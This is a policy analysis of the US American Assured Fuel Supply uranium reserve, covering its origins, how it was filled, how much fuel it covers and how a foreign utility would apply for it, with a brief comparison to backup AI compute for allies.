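# The American Assured Fuel Supply and reserves held by supplier states

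## What the reserve is and why the United States created it

The American Assured Fuel Supply (AAFS) is a stock of low-enriched uranium that the US Department of Energy owns and offers for sale to nuclear power plants when the market cannot supply them. The department made it by diluting 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium, the category that includes weapons material. The department's *Notice of Availability* (2011), which opened the reserve to applicants, gave its expected size as about 230 tonnes, or roughly six refuellings of an average 1,000-megawatt reactor. Plants in the United States and abroad may request the uranium through American companies. They pay the market price, so the reserve protects them against running out of fuel but not against high prices.

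The uranium is stored at a Westinghouse site in Columbia, South Carolina. By May 2024, the Department of Energy had received one application, which the applicant withdrew before officials acted on it, according to the department's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection of Information* (2024). The department added that there had never been a complete disruption of the world's supply of low-enriched uranium. The reserve has therefore gone unused for more than a decade, and its value depends mostly on whether its intended users believe they could get fuel from it.

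The U.S. government owns the reserve, but it also licenses exports of American reactor fuel and wants American firms to win the business. Insurance usually comes from someone other than the seller. If a foreign utility lost its fuel because of an accident at a plant, the U.S. government would have every reason to help. But if the loss resulted from a dispute between the U.S. government and the utility's own, the utility would have to seek relief from the party that caused it. Much of the reserve's design, and the case for copying it, depends on whether the government of a selling country can also insure its customers.

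### From ore to reactor fuel

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and only 0.7% is uranium-235. Most reactors can't sustain a chain reaction unless the share of uranium-235 is raised. In *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how ore becomes fuel. Mining companies dig up the ore and mill it or, as is now more common in the United States, pump acid or alkaline solutions through the ore underground and recover the uranium from the liquid. Both methods produce a solid oxide. A conversion plant combines the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which is shipped as a solid and turns to gas when heated. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in the gas. Another plant then turns the hexafluoride back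 into an oxide, and a fabricator presses the oxide powder into ceramic pellets, loads them into zirconium-alloy tubes and bundles the tubes into assemblies for the reactor.

The AAFS holds enriched uranium hexafluoride, generally with 4.95% uranium-235. A utility that drew on the reserve would still need a fabricator to make the uranium into fuel.

Enrichment is the politically sensitive step because the same machines can produce both low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains less than 20% uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains 20% or more. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to below 5%. In a gas centrifuge, the hexafluoride spins at high speed inside a cylinder. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the lighter ones, which carry uranium-235, collect nearer the centre. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so the operator feeds the enriched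 gas into the next machine and sends the depleted gas back to the previous one, through a long chain called a cascade.

The arithmetic of enrichment makes the overlap worse than those percentages suggest. Enrichment companies sell their effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation gives each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its fraction x of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

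The work needed is the total value of the product and the waste, minus the total value of the uranium fed in. If the feed is natural uranium and the waste still contains 0.25% uranium-235, a kilogram of uranium at 4.95%, the AAFS grade, takes about 7.8 SWU. A kilogram at 90%, a typical weapons grade, takes about 208 SWU. But that second kilogram can be made from about 21 kilograms of the 4.95% material, which already took about 165 SWU to produce, so only about 43 SWU remain. Nearly four-fifths of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is therefore done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. This is because enrichment to reactor grade removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium at 4.95% has about 19.

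GAO puts the yearly needs of the 96 large American power reactors at about 2,000 tonnes of LEU and 15 million SWU, an average of about 156,000 SWU per reactor. On the assumptions above, the same amount of enrichment work would produce about 750 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% a year. A country that built an enrichment plant to feed one large reactor would therefore have enough enrichment capacity for a weapons programme, whatever it intended at the time.

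One planned American plant would have both uses. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, intends to build a pilot centrifuge plant in Tennessee. GAO reports that the plant may at first make LEU for reactors that produce tritium, a gas used in warheads, and that NNSA expects to convert it around 2049 to make HEU for the Navy's reactors.

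### Why an assured supply might keep a country from enriching

A supplier can sell LEU without selling the machines that made it, so the customer can generate electricity without gaining a direct route to a bomb. But the customer has to trust the supplier, and there are few suppliers to choose from. Four companies hold more than 99% of the world's enrichment capacity, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that GAO quotes, and a Russian company accounts for about 40%. The United States itself imported about 81% of the enrichment its power plants needed in 2024.

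A government that worries about being cut off from nuclear fuel can enrich uranium itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2012 report *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, securing fuel is a major justification for building an enrichment plant, so proposals to discourage new plants have concentrated on other ways of guaranteeing the fuel. A believable backup supply would give a government less reason to build its own plant. The Department of Energy gave the same rationale for the AAFS in *The American Assured Fuel Supply Program*, saying that an assured supply from American companies to operators in countries new to nuclear power would help curb the spread of enrichment facilities.

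This reasoning fits a government that really is worried about fuel, but one that wants to keep the option of building a bomb has no reason to give up centrifuges for a guarantee of LEU, although the guarantee does remove its most respectable justification for having them. It is also unclear how many countries would have enriched uranium without an assurance. The Congressional Research Service recalled that attempts in the 1970s to limit the spread of the technology failed, but that cost, technical difficulty and a slump in the nuclear market still deterred many states. If a country never builds a plant, it is hard to tell whether an assurance or the price of centrifuges was the reason.

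Some of the intended customers disliked the idea on principle. The Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Proposes Nuclear Fuel Safety Net* that governments such as Iran's contended that giving up enrichment would deny them a technology they had a right to and leave them dependent on outside suppliers. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, objected in *The Bush Proposals to Curb Nuclear Proliferation* to the "highly discriminatory character" of the American version, which let countries that already enriched uranium continue. A credible fuel reserve can ease the fear of dependence, but it does not address the complaint of unequal treatment.

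Governments that depend on foreign AI compute (the specialised chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models) face a similar choice. They can rent computing capacity or buy chips from abroad, which is usually quicker and cheaper, and accept that a foreign company or government may one day cut them off. Or they can pay for their own capacity, perhaps more than they would want on commercial grounds. If a supplier government held backup compute for its allies, the aim would be to make buying feel safe enough. The parallel is weaker for suppliers. Washington had a specific danger in mind when it asked customers not to enrich, while a country that sells compute may simply prefer that its allies go on buying. Self-sufficiency is also more a matter of degree in compute, because a domestic data centre full of imported chips still depends on foreign chip suppliers.

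### From the 2004 speech to the opening in 2011

The American offer grew out of the exposure of a network that sold nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, known as the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, confessed in early 2004 to running it. President George W. Bush (2004), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, said on 11 February that the network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with centrifuge designs and components and, in some cases, complete machines. He also described a "loophole" in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons renounce them and receive help with peaceful atomic energy, but the treaty does not stop them from producing bomb-usable material in a civilian programme.

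He proposed that the leading exporters ensure "reliable access at reasonable cost" to reactor fuel for states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel). He also proposed that the 40 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls, stop selling enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state without a full-scale, working plant. Critics said this rewrote the treaty. *Expand Nuclear Power, Block Proliferation, Energy Secretary Says* (2005) reports that Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman denied this in April 2005 and argued that the proposal strengthened the treaty.

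Bodman committed uranium to the promise that September in a videotaped address to the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. According to the IAEA's record of 26 September 2005, he announced that his department would reserve "up to 17" tonnes of HEU for an assured supply arrangement that the agency could verify. Later American documents give the figure as 17.4. In the same session, the British delegate, speaking for the European Union, also supported guarantees of access to fuel, saying it was important to encourage them because enrichment has both civil and military uses.

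In his message, Bodman spoke of access for "all responsible nations" and set no condition about enrichment. Two days later, Gregory Schulte, the American ambassador to the IAEA, wrote that the fuel was for states that forgo enrichment and reprocessing. The agency circulated his letter as *Communication dated 28 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). In the IAEA's Russian text of the letter, Schulte also presented the American uranium as a reserve to back a larger mechanism, which supplier states and the IAEA would set up together to deal with supply interruptions, with the agency in a central role. The Arms Control Association immediately noted that Washington would keep ownership of the stock and that Congress could restrict its use. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, wanted an "assurance" for every state that met apolitical criteria, whereas the Americans were offering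 "reliable access", which left more to their own judgement.

The department named its programme the Reliable Fuel Supply. In November 2006 the NNSA (2006) announced that it would look for a company to dilute the HEU. It valued the resulting LEU at about $750 million and expected to have it ready in 2010. Bodman said in the announcement that countries could then pursue nuclear power "without the burden of producing their own fuel". The work went to a contractor in June 2007.

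The reserve's terms changed between 2006 and 2011. The 2006 announcement described a policy for countries that refrained from enrichment and reprocessing. A later NNSA summary, *Presidential Initiatives*, referred only to eligible countries that met "certain nonproliferation criteria". The Congressional Research Service found a similar loosening in the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, the Bush administration's wider plan for international fuel supply, which by 2007 no longer asked countries to renounce enrichment and reprocessing explicitly. Congress also altered the reserve. When it voted $49.5 million in the 2008 budget towards a separate fuel bank under the IAEA, it said the bank freed the uranium that Bodman had set aside, and it recommended letting American buyers draw on the reserve as well.

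Energy Secretary Steven Chu signed the notice opening the reserve in May 2011, and the government published it that August under the reserve's new name, American Assured Fuel Supply. (The notice shortens the name to AFS; the Department of Energy now uses AAFS.) Foreign users had to have "good nonproliferation credentials", but the department did not define the phrase, which left the United States to decide who qualified. The notice did not require users to renounce enrichment. This made the offer easier to accept, but it meant that a country could qualify without making the promise Bush had wanted in return.

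By then the reserve also had a commercial purpose. World Nuclear News' *US makes nuclear fuel reserve available* quotes the NNSA as saying that the reserve's existence "should encourage other governments to see American nuclear vendors as preferable partners". In a shortage, these purposes could conflict. Officials concerned mainly with proliferation would save the uranium for the countries most tempted to enrich. Officials promoting exports would favor countries that buy from American vendors, and a Congress worried about electricity at home would want the uranium for American reactors.

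## Filling the reserve and measuring what it covers

The less uranium the reserve holds, the more those purposes would conflict in a shortage. The Department of Energy largely settled the amount when it chose how to fill the reserve. It gave contractors 17.4 tonnes of surplus HEU, which they diluted into about 290 tonnes of LEU. About 230 tonnes went into the reserve, and the department used the other 60 to pay for the work.

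### The 2007 contract

The HEU for the reserve was already in government storage. The United States declared about 174 tonnes of HEU surplus to its defence needs in 1994, according to *Reactor and Material Supply*, a web page from Y-12, the Tennessee weapons complex that processes the country's HEU. The government had been diluting this surplus for years and turning most of it into reactor fuel. It had diluted more than 146 tonnes by October 2015, according to the Department of Energy's *Tritium And Enriched Uranium Management Plan Through 2060* (2015), and the reserve took about an eighth of that amount. Setting the uranium aside committed the department to little, because the same HEU could still become fuel for American plants if the department dropped the foreign part of the plan, as its environmental analysis *Disposition of Surplus Highly Enriched Uranium* (2007) noted.

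On 29 June 2007 the NNSA awarded the contract to WesDyne International, a subsidiary of the reactor and fuel company Westinghouse. A subcontractor, Nuclear Fuel Services, would dilute the HEU at Erwin, Tennessee, and WesDyne would store the LEU at Westinghouse's fuel plant in Columbia. The NNSA had few private firms to choose from. Only two in the country had licences to process HEU, and by 2011 one owned the other (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2011).

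The first HEU left Y-12 in August 2007. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Awards Contract for Reliable Fuel Supply Program* (2007) gave 2010 as the finishing date, but the Department of Energy's opening notice in the Federal Register (2011) gave 2012. The department's *Excess Uranium Inventory Management Plan* (2013) reported that the NNSA had diluted the whole batch.

Bodman had promised an arrangement that the IAEA could verify. The National Nuclear Security Administration described the downblending as "eligible for IAEA inspection", but this did not guarantee an inspection, because the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, offers civil facilities and the agency chooses which to visit. The announcement made no similar offer for the stored LEU, which a foreign customer might care about more. Inspectors at Erwin could confirm that the weapons material was gone, but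 someone would have to check the store in Columbia to confirm that the promised fuel was still there.

### How the contractors diluted the uranium

The department had studied downblending uranium as a liquid solution, as molten metal and as hexafluoride, and it chose the liquid solution for the reserve. Workers dissolve HEU in nitric acid to make a solution called uranyl nitrate, then mix in a solution of much less enriched uranium until the blend has the right share of uranium-235. Downblending is far easier than enriching uranium, and reversing it would require an enrichment plant.

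Mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amounts follow a simple balance:

LEU / HEU = (h − d) / (p − d)

Here h is the percentage of uranium-235 in the HEU, d the percentage in the diluent and p the percentage in the product. The published totals are 290 tonnes of LEU from 17.4 tonnes of HEU, or about 16.7 tonnes of LEU for each tonne of HEU. If the diluent was natural uranium at 0.711% and the product was at 4.95%, the HEU must have averaged about 71%.

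At 4.95% enrichment, 290 tonnes of LEU contain about 14.4 tonnes of uranium-235. The diluent weighed about 273 tonnes and supplied 1.9 tonnes of this. The other 12.4 tonnes came from the 17.4 tonnes of HEU, which was 71% uranium-235.

The 71% figure is inferred from rounded totals and assumes that the contractors diluted the HEU with natural uranium. If they had used depleted uranium at 0.25%, the HEU would have averaged about 79%. Natural uranium is the better guess. The Department of Energy says that the company that diluted a similar stock a few years later supplied natural uranium as the diluent, and in 2013 the department expected its contractors to buy about 500 tonnes of natural uranium for dilution by 2018. If the guess is right, the batch must have included a good deal of HEU enriched to less than the 90% typical of weapons-grade material.

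Diluting the uranium to make it unfit for weapons wasted about a fifth of the enrichment work the government had paid for. By the formula given earlier, with waste containing 0.25% uranium-235, it takes about 2.8 million SWU to make 17.4 tonnes of uranium enriched to 71%, but only about 2.3 million to make 290 tonnes enriched to 4.95%.

### Paying in uranium

The contractors' 60 tonnes made up about 21% of the LEU. The National Nuclear Security Administration called this a "small fraction" and said WesDyne would sell it over three to four years.

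The announcement gave no price in dollars. In 2006 the NNSA had valued the LEU it expected from the project at about $750 million, which would make 60 tonnes worth about $155 million. World Nuclear News' *Contract to downblend weapons-grade uranium* reports that under a second contract the same companies were to receive $209 million for diluting 12.1 tonnes of HEU and storing the product. At that rate per tonne, the reserve's 17.4 tonnes would have cost about $300 million. The true cost may lie outside this range, since the two contracts may not have covered the same services.

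Paying contractors in uranium reduces the need to ask Congress for money, but it makes the size of the reserve depend on the price of LEU. The share paid to contractors rose under the second contract, which was meant to supply a backup for a planned reactor fuel containing surplus weapons plutonium. In 2008 the Department of Energy expected 12.1 tonnes of HEU to yield about 220 tonnes of LEU. It expected to keep about 170 tonnes, leaving 23% for the contractors. The department later enlarged the project to 17.1 tonnes of HEU, and it reports that the contractor kept about 40% of the LEU overall. Under the 2013 plan, the contractor was to receive more than half of the LEU from the last 11.4 tonnes of HEU, or about 120 of 224 tonnes. The fall in the price of enriched uranium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 probably explains much of the increase.

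The reserve got better terms because it came first. If the contractors had kept 40% of its 290 tonnes, about 174 tonnes would have remained, enough for four or five refuellings instead of six.

When the government pays downblending contractors in LEU, the energy secretary must by law find that the transfers will not significantly harm American companies that mine, convert or enrich uranium. The May 2012 finding covered LEU equivalent to up to 400 tonnes of natural uranium a year for these contractors. A larger reserve might therefore have taken longer to pay for, even with plenty of HEU available.

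### What is stored in Columbia

The National Nuclear Security Administration planned to keep only 40 of the reserve's 230 tonnes of uranium in storage at Columbia. Westinghouse could use the other 190 or so in its working inventory, the uranium that passes through the plant as it makes fuel for its customers, as long as it supplied LEU when the department asked for it. Most of the reserve is therefore like a bank deposit, a quantity of LEU that the department owns and Westinghouse must supply on demand.

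The Department of Energy expected the diluted uranium to leave Erwin as uranyl nitrate or as an oxide, yet buyers from the reserve are to receive hexafluoride. An exchange may explain the difference. Fuel plants regularly receive hexafluoride from enrichment companies, so Westinghouse could turn the department's uranium into fuel and later hand over the same amount of hexafluoride from its own deliveries.

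Under this arrangement, the department needed no new building, and the plant could hold the uranium under its existing licence. The LEU is already at a plant that makes reactor fuel, so a utility that uses Westinghouse fuel would need one fewer shipment.

The arrangement is weak because it depends on Westinghouse having LEU when the department asks for it. This risk is small in normal times, because a fuel plant always has material coming in. But the department would probably ask during a disruption, when Westinghouse's deliveries might be late and its other customers would be pressing for their own fuel. The 40 tonnes in storage would cover about one refuelling. How quickly a second customer could get fuel would depend on Westinghouse's contract terms and what was in the plant at the time.

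In guidance for applicants, the Department of Energy (2013) offered no assurance about the uranium's quality except that Westinghouse would be able to certify that it met the industry's standard specification.

### How far 230 tonnes would go

The reserve contains about 1.8 million SWU of enrichment, or about 7.8 SWU per kilogram, assuming the enrichment plant leaves about 0.25% uranium-235 in its waste. The total rises to about 2.0 million if the waste contains 0.2% and falls to about 1.6 million at 0.3%. The Department of Energy reports that in 2012 it bought 299,000 SWU, supplied 409 tonnes of natural uranium and received 47.6 tonnes of LEU. Those quantities are consistent with LEU enriched to about 4.2% and waste containing about 0.25%, which supports the middle assumption.

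The simpler official measure is six reloads of about 38 tonnes each. A reload is the fresh fuel added at one refuelling, roughly a third of the core. The 2015 plan equated four reloads with 173 tonnes at the same enrichment, and at that rate the reserve would hold a little over five. But the plan was counting fuel for reactors that also make tritium for warheads, and these reactors can need more fresh fuel than usual. Six is a fair estimate for an ordinary plant.

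The reserve could also yield slightly more fuel if a buyer needed a lower enrichment and diluted the uranium again. It is enriched to 4.95%, near the top of the range that most power reactors use. Mixing 230 tonnes with natural uranium to reach 4.4% would produce about 264 tonnes.

Six reloads would last a single plant about nine years if it refuelled every 18 months. That would give a country with one reactor more than enough time to find another supplier or settle a dispute. The reserve would help a country about to open its first plant less, because a new reactor needs a full core before it can start. If each reload is a third of a core, the reserve could supply about two full cores.

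The same stock looks tiny compared with the demand of a whole market. GAO reports that the 96 large American reactors need about 2,000 tonnes of LEU a year, or about 21 tonnes each. It also reports that Russia supplied about 20% of American demand in 2024, or roughly 400 tonnes. Congress has banned those imports, with waivers possible until the end of 2027. Sobalvarro (2025), in a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper, estimated that ending them would leave a gap of roughly 486 tonnes by 2028, which the United States would probably have to cover with more imports from friendly countries.

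| If the reserve had to supply | Tonnes of LEU a year | 230 tonnes would last |
|---|---|---|
| One average American reactor | 21 | 11 years |
| The Russian share of American demand in 2024 | about 400 | 7 months |
| The gap Sobalvarro expects by 2028 | 486 | just under 6 months |
| All 96 large American reactors | about 2,000 | 6 weeks |

Measured by enrichment work, the result for the whole fleet is almost the same, since the reserve's 1.8 million SWU is about 12% of the 15 million the fleet needs in a year. If the large centrifuge plant that Urenco USA runs in New Mexico were lost, the reserve could replace only about five months of its output, which the trade journal Power Magazine puts at about 4.3 million SWU a year.

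The six-week figure is a little misleading, since utilities would not all need fuel on the same day. If reactors refuel every 18 months, about a third of them do so in any half-year. About 32 American reactors would therefore need refuelling during a six-month stoppage, and the reserve could supply perhaps six or seven of them. Many of the others would have stocks of their own. The market-data company S&P Global reports that American companies held almost 170 million pounds of uranium, measured as its oxide, at the end of 2025, the most since 2003. Measured the same way, the reserve is 5 to 6 million pounds, or about 3% of that. Some of the commercial uranium still has to be enriched, though, so that part would be little help if the shortage was in enrichment.

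How well the reserve works as insurance therefore depends on why the fuel ran out. It can supply a small customer that loses its supplier because of a political dispute or a failed contract, since that customer needs only about 1% of what the American fleet uses and nobody else is asking for help. But if a large enrichment company stops deliveries, many utilities lose fuel in the same months, and the reserve is too small to supply them all.

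The department seems to have understood this, since its 2011 notice described the reserve as "modest in size" and said that it was not meant to replace the market. But the notice allowed sales only after buyers had exhausted every other option in the market. Buyers are most likely to do that in a general shortage, when 230 tonnes would help least. A customer could also run out of options because suppliers refuse to serve it while the market is otherwise working. The reserve is big enough for that customer, provided that the United States is willing to sell.

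### The current stock and the problem of refilling it

There appears to be no recent public figure for how much uranium the reserve holds. The department forecast the 230 tonnes in the 2011 notice before downblending had finished. The 2013 plan confirmed that the HEU was gone and described the reserve as a backup or emergency supply, with no firm date for any of it to enter the market, but did not list the reserve's LEU separately in its inventory tables. The reserve may have grown slightly, because the plan also said that the department would keep LEU from later downblending "as part of the AFS" and the backup for plutonium fuel, though it did not say how much would go to each.

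The best estimate of the reserve's size is still about 230 tonnes, because the programme's only application was withdrawn and no sale had reduced the stock by May 2024. But that figure is inferred from the lack of sales. A government considering relying on the reserve would want a dated count that lists the uranium in storage separately from the uranium Westinghouse owes.

Congress has since made it a legal duty to replace the uranium after a sale, which would be harder than collecting the original stock. In 2015 the Department of Energy had roughly 40 tonnes of usable surplus HEU left to dilute, and GAO reports that the NNSA expects to finish its existing downblending programme by 2027. Unless the government gives up more HEU from its military stocks, a second 230 tonnes would have to come from enrichment plants. Producing it would take about 2,300 tonnes of natural uranium and 1.8 million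 SWU, and the department would be competing for both with the utilities the reserve is supposed to protect.

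## How a foreign reactor operator would obtain the fuel

Officials have good reason to examine every request for the uranium closely, because it would be hard to replace. This scrutiny matters most to a foreign utility, which cannot send the request itself and needs several American agencies to agree.

A hypothetical utility runs one 1,000-megawatt reactor in a country with no enrichment plant. It refuels every 18 months with about 38 tonnes of LEU and buys the enrichment from a single foreign company. A year before the next refuelling, that company cancels the delivery. If the fabricator needs the uranium six months before the refuelling, the utility has six months to find a replacement supply.

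### Finding an American company to apply

Under the Department of Energy's 2011 notice, only a "U.S. person" may buy from the reserve, and a foreign operator has to ask through its American supplier. The term covers private citizens as well as companies, but in 2024 the department said it expected applications mainly from large LEU suppliers and fuel fabricators.

The hypothetical utility has no existing American supplier to call, and the notice doesn't require any American company to help it. It also doesn't limit what a company may charge when it resells the uranium. A company might agree readily to gain a new customer, but the utility would be bargaining with little time and few alternatives.

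Westinghouse is an obvious candidate because it makes fuel and already holds the uranium. If a competitor applied instead, Westinghouse might have to give up LEU from its working inventory to help a rival win a customer, possibly during a shortage. The department would have to make sure Westinghouse released the LEU promptly.

The application goes by post. In 2021 the Department of Energy also accepted applications by email, but by 2024 it accepted only paper ones and was still planning a central email address.

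### Proving that the market cannot supply the fuel

The company must show that the utility has lost its supply and cannot replace it. The 2011 notice allows a sale only if the department confirms a disruption "that cannot be addressed by normal market mechanisms". The department did not define a disruption or a normal market, so its officials must decide what counts.

The applicant's evidence would consist mostly of refusals from suppliers. The application requirements in the Federal Register (2013) include facts showing that LEU is unavailable "in the timeframe that it is needed". The Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement* for the 2017 renewal of the application adds that applicants must list the providers they approached. The department estimates that the paperwork takes an applicant eight hours, which almost certainly does not include the search for fuel. Four companies hold nearly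 all the world's enrichment capacity, so the utility could approach the main producers within days. But traders, fabricators and other utilities may also have uranium to sell or lend.

Some offers would be hard to classify. A Russian company might be able to deliver on time when the utility's government has banned Russian fuel, or a trader might offer uranium at three times the usual price. In either case, the department could refuse the utility's application because someone is willing to sell, and the utility could not know the decision beforehand.

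The department's later paperwork describes a much stricter test. In 2024 it wrote that an American company could apply if there were "no suppliers anywhere in the world able to supply LEU to an end-user", which it called an unprecedented disruption of global supply. The 2021 paperwork used the same words, but the 2017 version referred to suppliers able to supply "a U.S. company". That difference could determine whether a utility qualifies when suppliers refuse to serve it for political reasons. An American company could probably still buy LEU for its other customers, so the utility would fail the 2017 test. It might pass the 2024 test if officials treated suppliers that refuse to sell as unable to supply.

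The table applies each wording literally to three situations.

| Source of the wording | All suppliers have stopped delivering | Suppliers refuse only this utility | Suppliers can deliver, but too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, 2011 notice | Qualifies | Probably qualifies | Unclear |
| Federal Register, 2013 application requirements | Qualifies | Probably qualifies | Qualifies |
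| Department of Energy, 2017 paperwork | Qualifies | Does not qualify | Probably does not qualify |
| Department of Energy, 2024 paperwork | Qualifies | Unclear | Probably does not qualify |

The 2011 wording should govern, because the department wrote the later sentences to justify its estimate of how many people would fill in the form, and NNSA's *Agency Information Collection Extension* (2024) still referred applicants to the 2011 and 2013 notices. But the office that handled this renewal also receives the applications and chairs the committee that reviews them, so the strict later wording is reasonable evidence of how its staff think about the reserve. If they applied it, they might refuse fuel to a single customer whose supply had been cut off, the kind of customer the reserve is best able to help.

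The department has been more flexible in applying a similar test to the ban on Russian uranium, which it can waive for companies that demonstrate a lack of available LEU. GAO reports that the department granted waivers to Centrus, an American supplier of enriched uranium, in 2024 and 2025 so that it could deliver to utilities on the promised dates. Other companies were still selling LEU at the time. The comparison is imperfect because the law also allows waivers in the national interest, and a waiver uses none of the government's uranium. Still, the waivers suggest that officials can consider one company's deadlines without waiting for the whole market to fail.

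### Which countries qualify

The American company must also show that the foreign user has "good nonproliferation credentials". The department has never listed what these are, so the hypothetical utility cannot check in advance whether it has them. The NNSA's 2006 description covered countries that refrained from enrichment and reprocessing. The utility could confirm years before it needed fuel that its country met this description, as long as the country did not reprocess used fuel or plan an enrichment plant.

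In its application, the company must state whether the country has outstanding issues with the IAEA over its comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the agency inspect all the country's nuclear material. An open dispute would presumably count against the country, but the department asks only for a description of the issues and does not automatically disqualify the country because of them. The application does not ask about enrichment or reprocessing.

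The two tests give different results for countries that enrich uranium for civilian use. The 2006 description would have excluded Japan and Brazil, which both do so under IAEA inspection, while the 2011 test could admit them. An official could argue for or against a sale to India, which has nuclear weapons and no comprehensive safeguards agreement but has had a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States since 2008.

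The 2011 test also made the offer less predictable, because officials would judge a country's credentials when it needed fuel, and it might then be in an unrelated dispute with the United States. The IAEA, by contrast, set the release conditions for its own fuel bank in advance.

### The decision in Washington

The application goes to the NNSA's nonproliferation office, which chairs the review committee. The other members come from the NNSA office that handles surplus nuclear material, the Department of Energy's offices for nuclear energy and environmental cleanup, and the legal offices of the NNSA and the department. Nobody on the committee represents the State Department, foreign customers or the IAEA.

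The committee makes a recommendation, and the Energy Secretary decides. If several companies apply at once, the department "reserves the right to prioritize requests", but the notice gives no order of priority. Officials could favour the reactor closest to running out of fuel, the country most likely to start enriching uranium, or the best customer of American companies.

A sale may also need a finding, like the one for the downblending contractors, that it will not have "an adverse material impact" on American uranium companies. Section 3112(d) of the USEC Privatization Act, the 1996 law under which the government sold its enrichment business, sets this requirement. It protects these companies because the government could undercut them by selling surplus uranium.

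Making one reload, 38 tonnes of LEU at the AAFS grade, takes about 390 tonnes of natural uranium if the enrichment plant leaves 0.25% uranium-235 in its waste. In 2012 the Secretary's finding for the downblending contractors covered about the same amount for a whole year.

In a general shortage, the finding should be easy to make because producers would have little left to sell. It could be harder if one utility has lost its supply while the rest of the market is working. An American producer might argue that it could have served the customer a few months later, or that the sale would lower prices. The Secretary would have to judge how large an effect is "material". The evidence for the release trigger would help, because if the company has shown that nobody will sell to the utility in time, a sale from the reserve takes little business from anyone.

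For a foreign sale, the Department of Energy also needs the State Department's agreement and must consult the Commerce and Defense departments, which cannot block the sale. The notice does not limit the State Department to objections about proliferation, so that department could also object because of a trade dispute or a war. It could even block a sale to a utility that lost its fuel because of a dispute between its government and the United States.

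The notice sets no deadline for these decisions. The department promises to respond within "a reasonable time period", taking account of the requester's needs and "other relevant and necessary governmental interests". It can ask for more information as often as it likes. The notice does not require officials to explain a refusal and provides no appeal.

The department estimates that its staff would spend an average of 18 hours on each application, so a delay of several months would probably mean that officials disagreed or were waiting for another agency. Such a delay could be as bad as a refusal for a utility with six months to find its fuel, and no official would have to take responsibility for refusing.

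According to the Government Accountability Office, an executive order of May 2025 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up its licensing decisions by setting fixed deadlines, including a limit of 18 months for applications to build and operate a new reactor.

### The export licence and the agreement behind it

The 2011 notice also requires the American company to "obtain or possess" an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil nuclear plants and materials. A fabricator that regularly ships fuel to the utility's country may already have a suitable licence, which could shorten the process by months. A company without one can still apply for the uranium, because the department asks only what steps it will take to get the licence, but it would be wise to start both applications at the same time.

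Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American companies can get a licence to export reactor fuel only if the buyer's government has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The other government usually promises to use the material only for peaceful purposes, guard it properly and accept IAEA inspection. It also agrees to ask for American consent before it enriches the uranium further, reprocesses the used fuel or passes either to another country. The president submits the agreement to Congress for review.

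Negotiating an agreement with the United States can take years, so a country without one would probably not get it in time for a refuelling. In practice, the agreement is therefore the first test of eligibility. It permits trade but does not oblige the United States to sell anything, including fuel from the reserve.

The conditions also stay with the uranium. Even if the hypothetical utility had never used American material before, its country would still need US permission to reprocess this reload decades later. A government that wanted the reserve in order to be less dependent on foreign suppliers might find this hard to accept.

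Before the commission issues the licence, the executive branch, coordinated by the State Department, gives its view of whether the export would harm American security. This gives the State Department a second opportunity to stop the uranium if relations worsen after it has agreed to the sale. The commission then makes its own finding. If it refuses, the president can still authorise the export, although Congress can object. Some foreign customers in earlier decades had trouble getting American fuel at the licensing stage.

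### Paying for the uranium

The utility would not know the price when its supplier applied, because the department sets it at delivery. The department uses commercial price indices "to the extent practical" and must obtain reasonable value. At the NNSA's 2006 valuation of about $2.6 million a tonne, a reload would cost about $100 million, but the price could be much higher in a shortage.

Officials also have some discretion over the price. Price indices depend on companies' trades and offers, and a disruption serious enough to open the reserve might leave few of them. The department would then have to rely more on its own judgement of the uranium's value.

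The American company takes ownership of the uranium at the Columbia site. From then on it is responsible for transport, insurance, safety and liability, and it would presumably pass these costs on to the utility.

The Department of Energy must pay the proceeds of a sale into the US Treasury, so it has no budgetary reason to hold out for a high price. Under the 2011 terms, it would have to find other money to replace a reload, which gives officials another reason to hesitate before selling one.

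### Turning the uranium into fuel

The utility would collect uranium hexafluoride, which cannot be used as reactor fuel. It turns to gas below 60°C and reacts with water, and most power reactors use very hot water as a coolant. GAO notes that fuel fabricators normally convert LEU hexafluoride back into oxide, so the utility would not need a separate contractor to do this.

The operator would need a fabricator whose assemblies fit its reactor, since their size and shape vary with the reactor's design. Its country's nuclear regulator also has to approve the fuel. The reserve best suits an operator that buys enrichment and fabrication from different companies, because its usual fabricator can use the American uranium in place of the lost delivery.

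The reserve would be much less useful if the supplier that stopped deliveries also made the assemblies. Many operators of Russian-designed reactors, for example, have traditionally bought finished fuel from Russia. They could obtain all the uranium they needed from South Carolina and still be unable to refuel until another company could make an approved assembly. Designing and licensing a new one can take years. A country that wants to rely on the reserve should therefore arrange a second source of assemblies before deliveries are interrupted.

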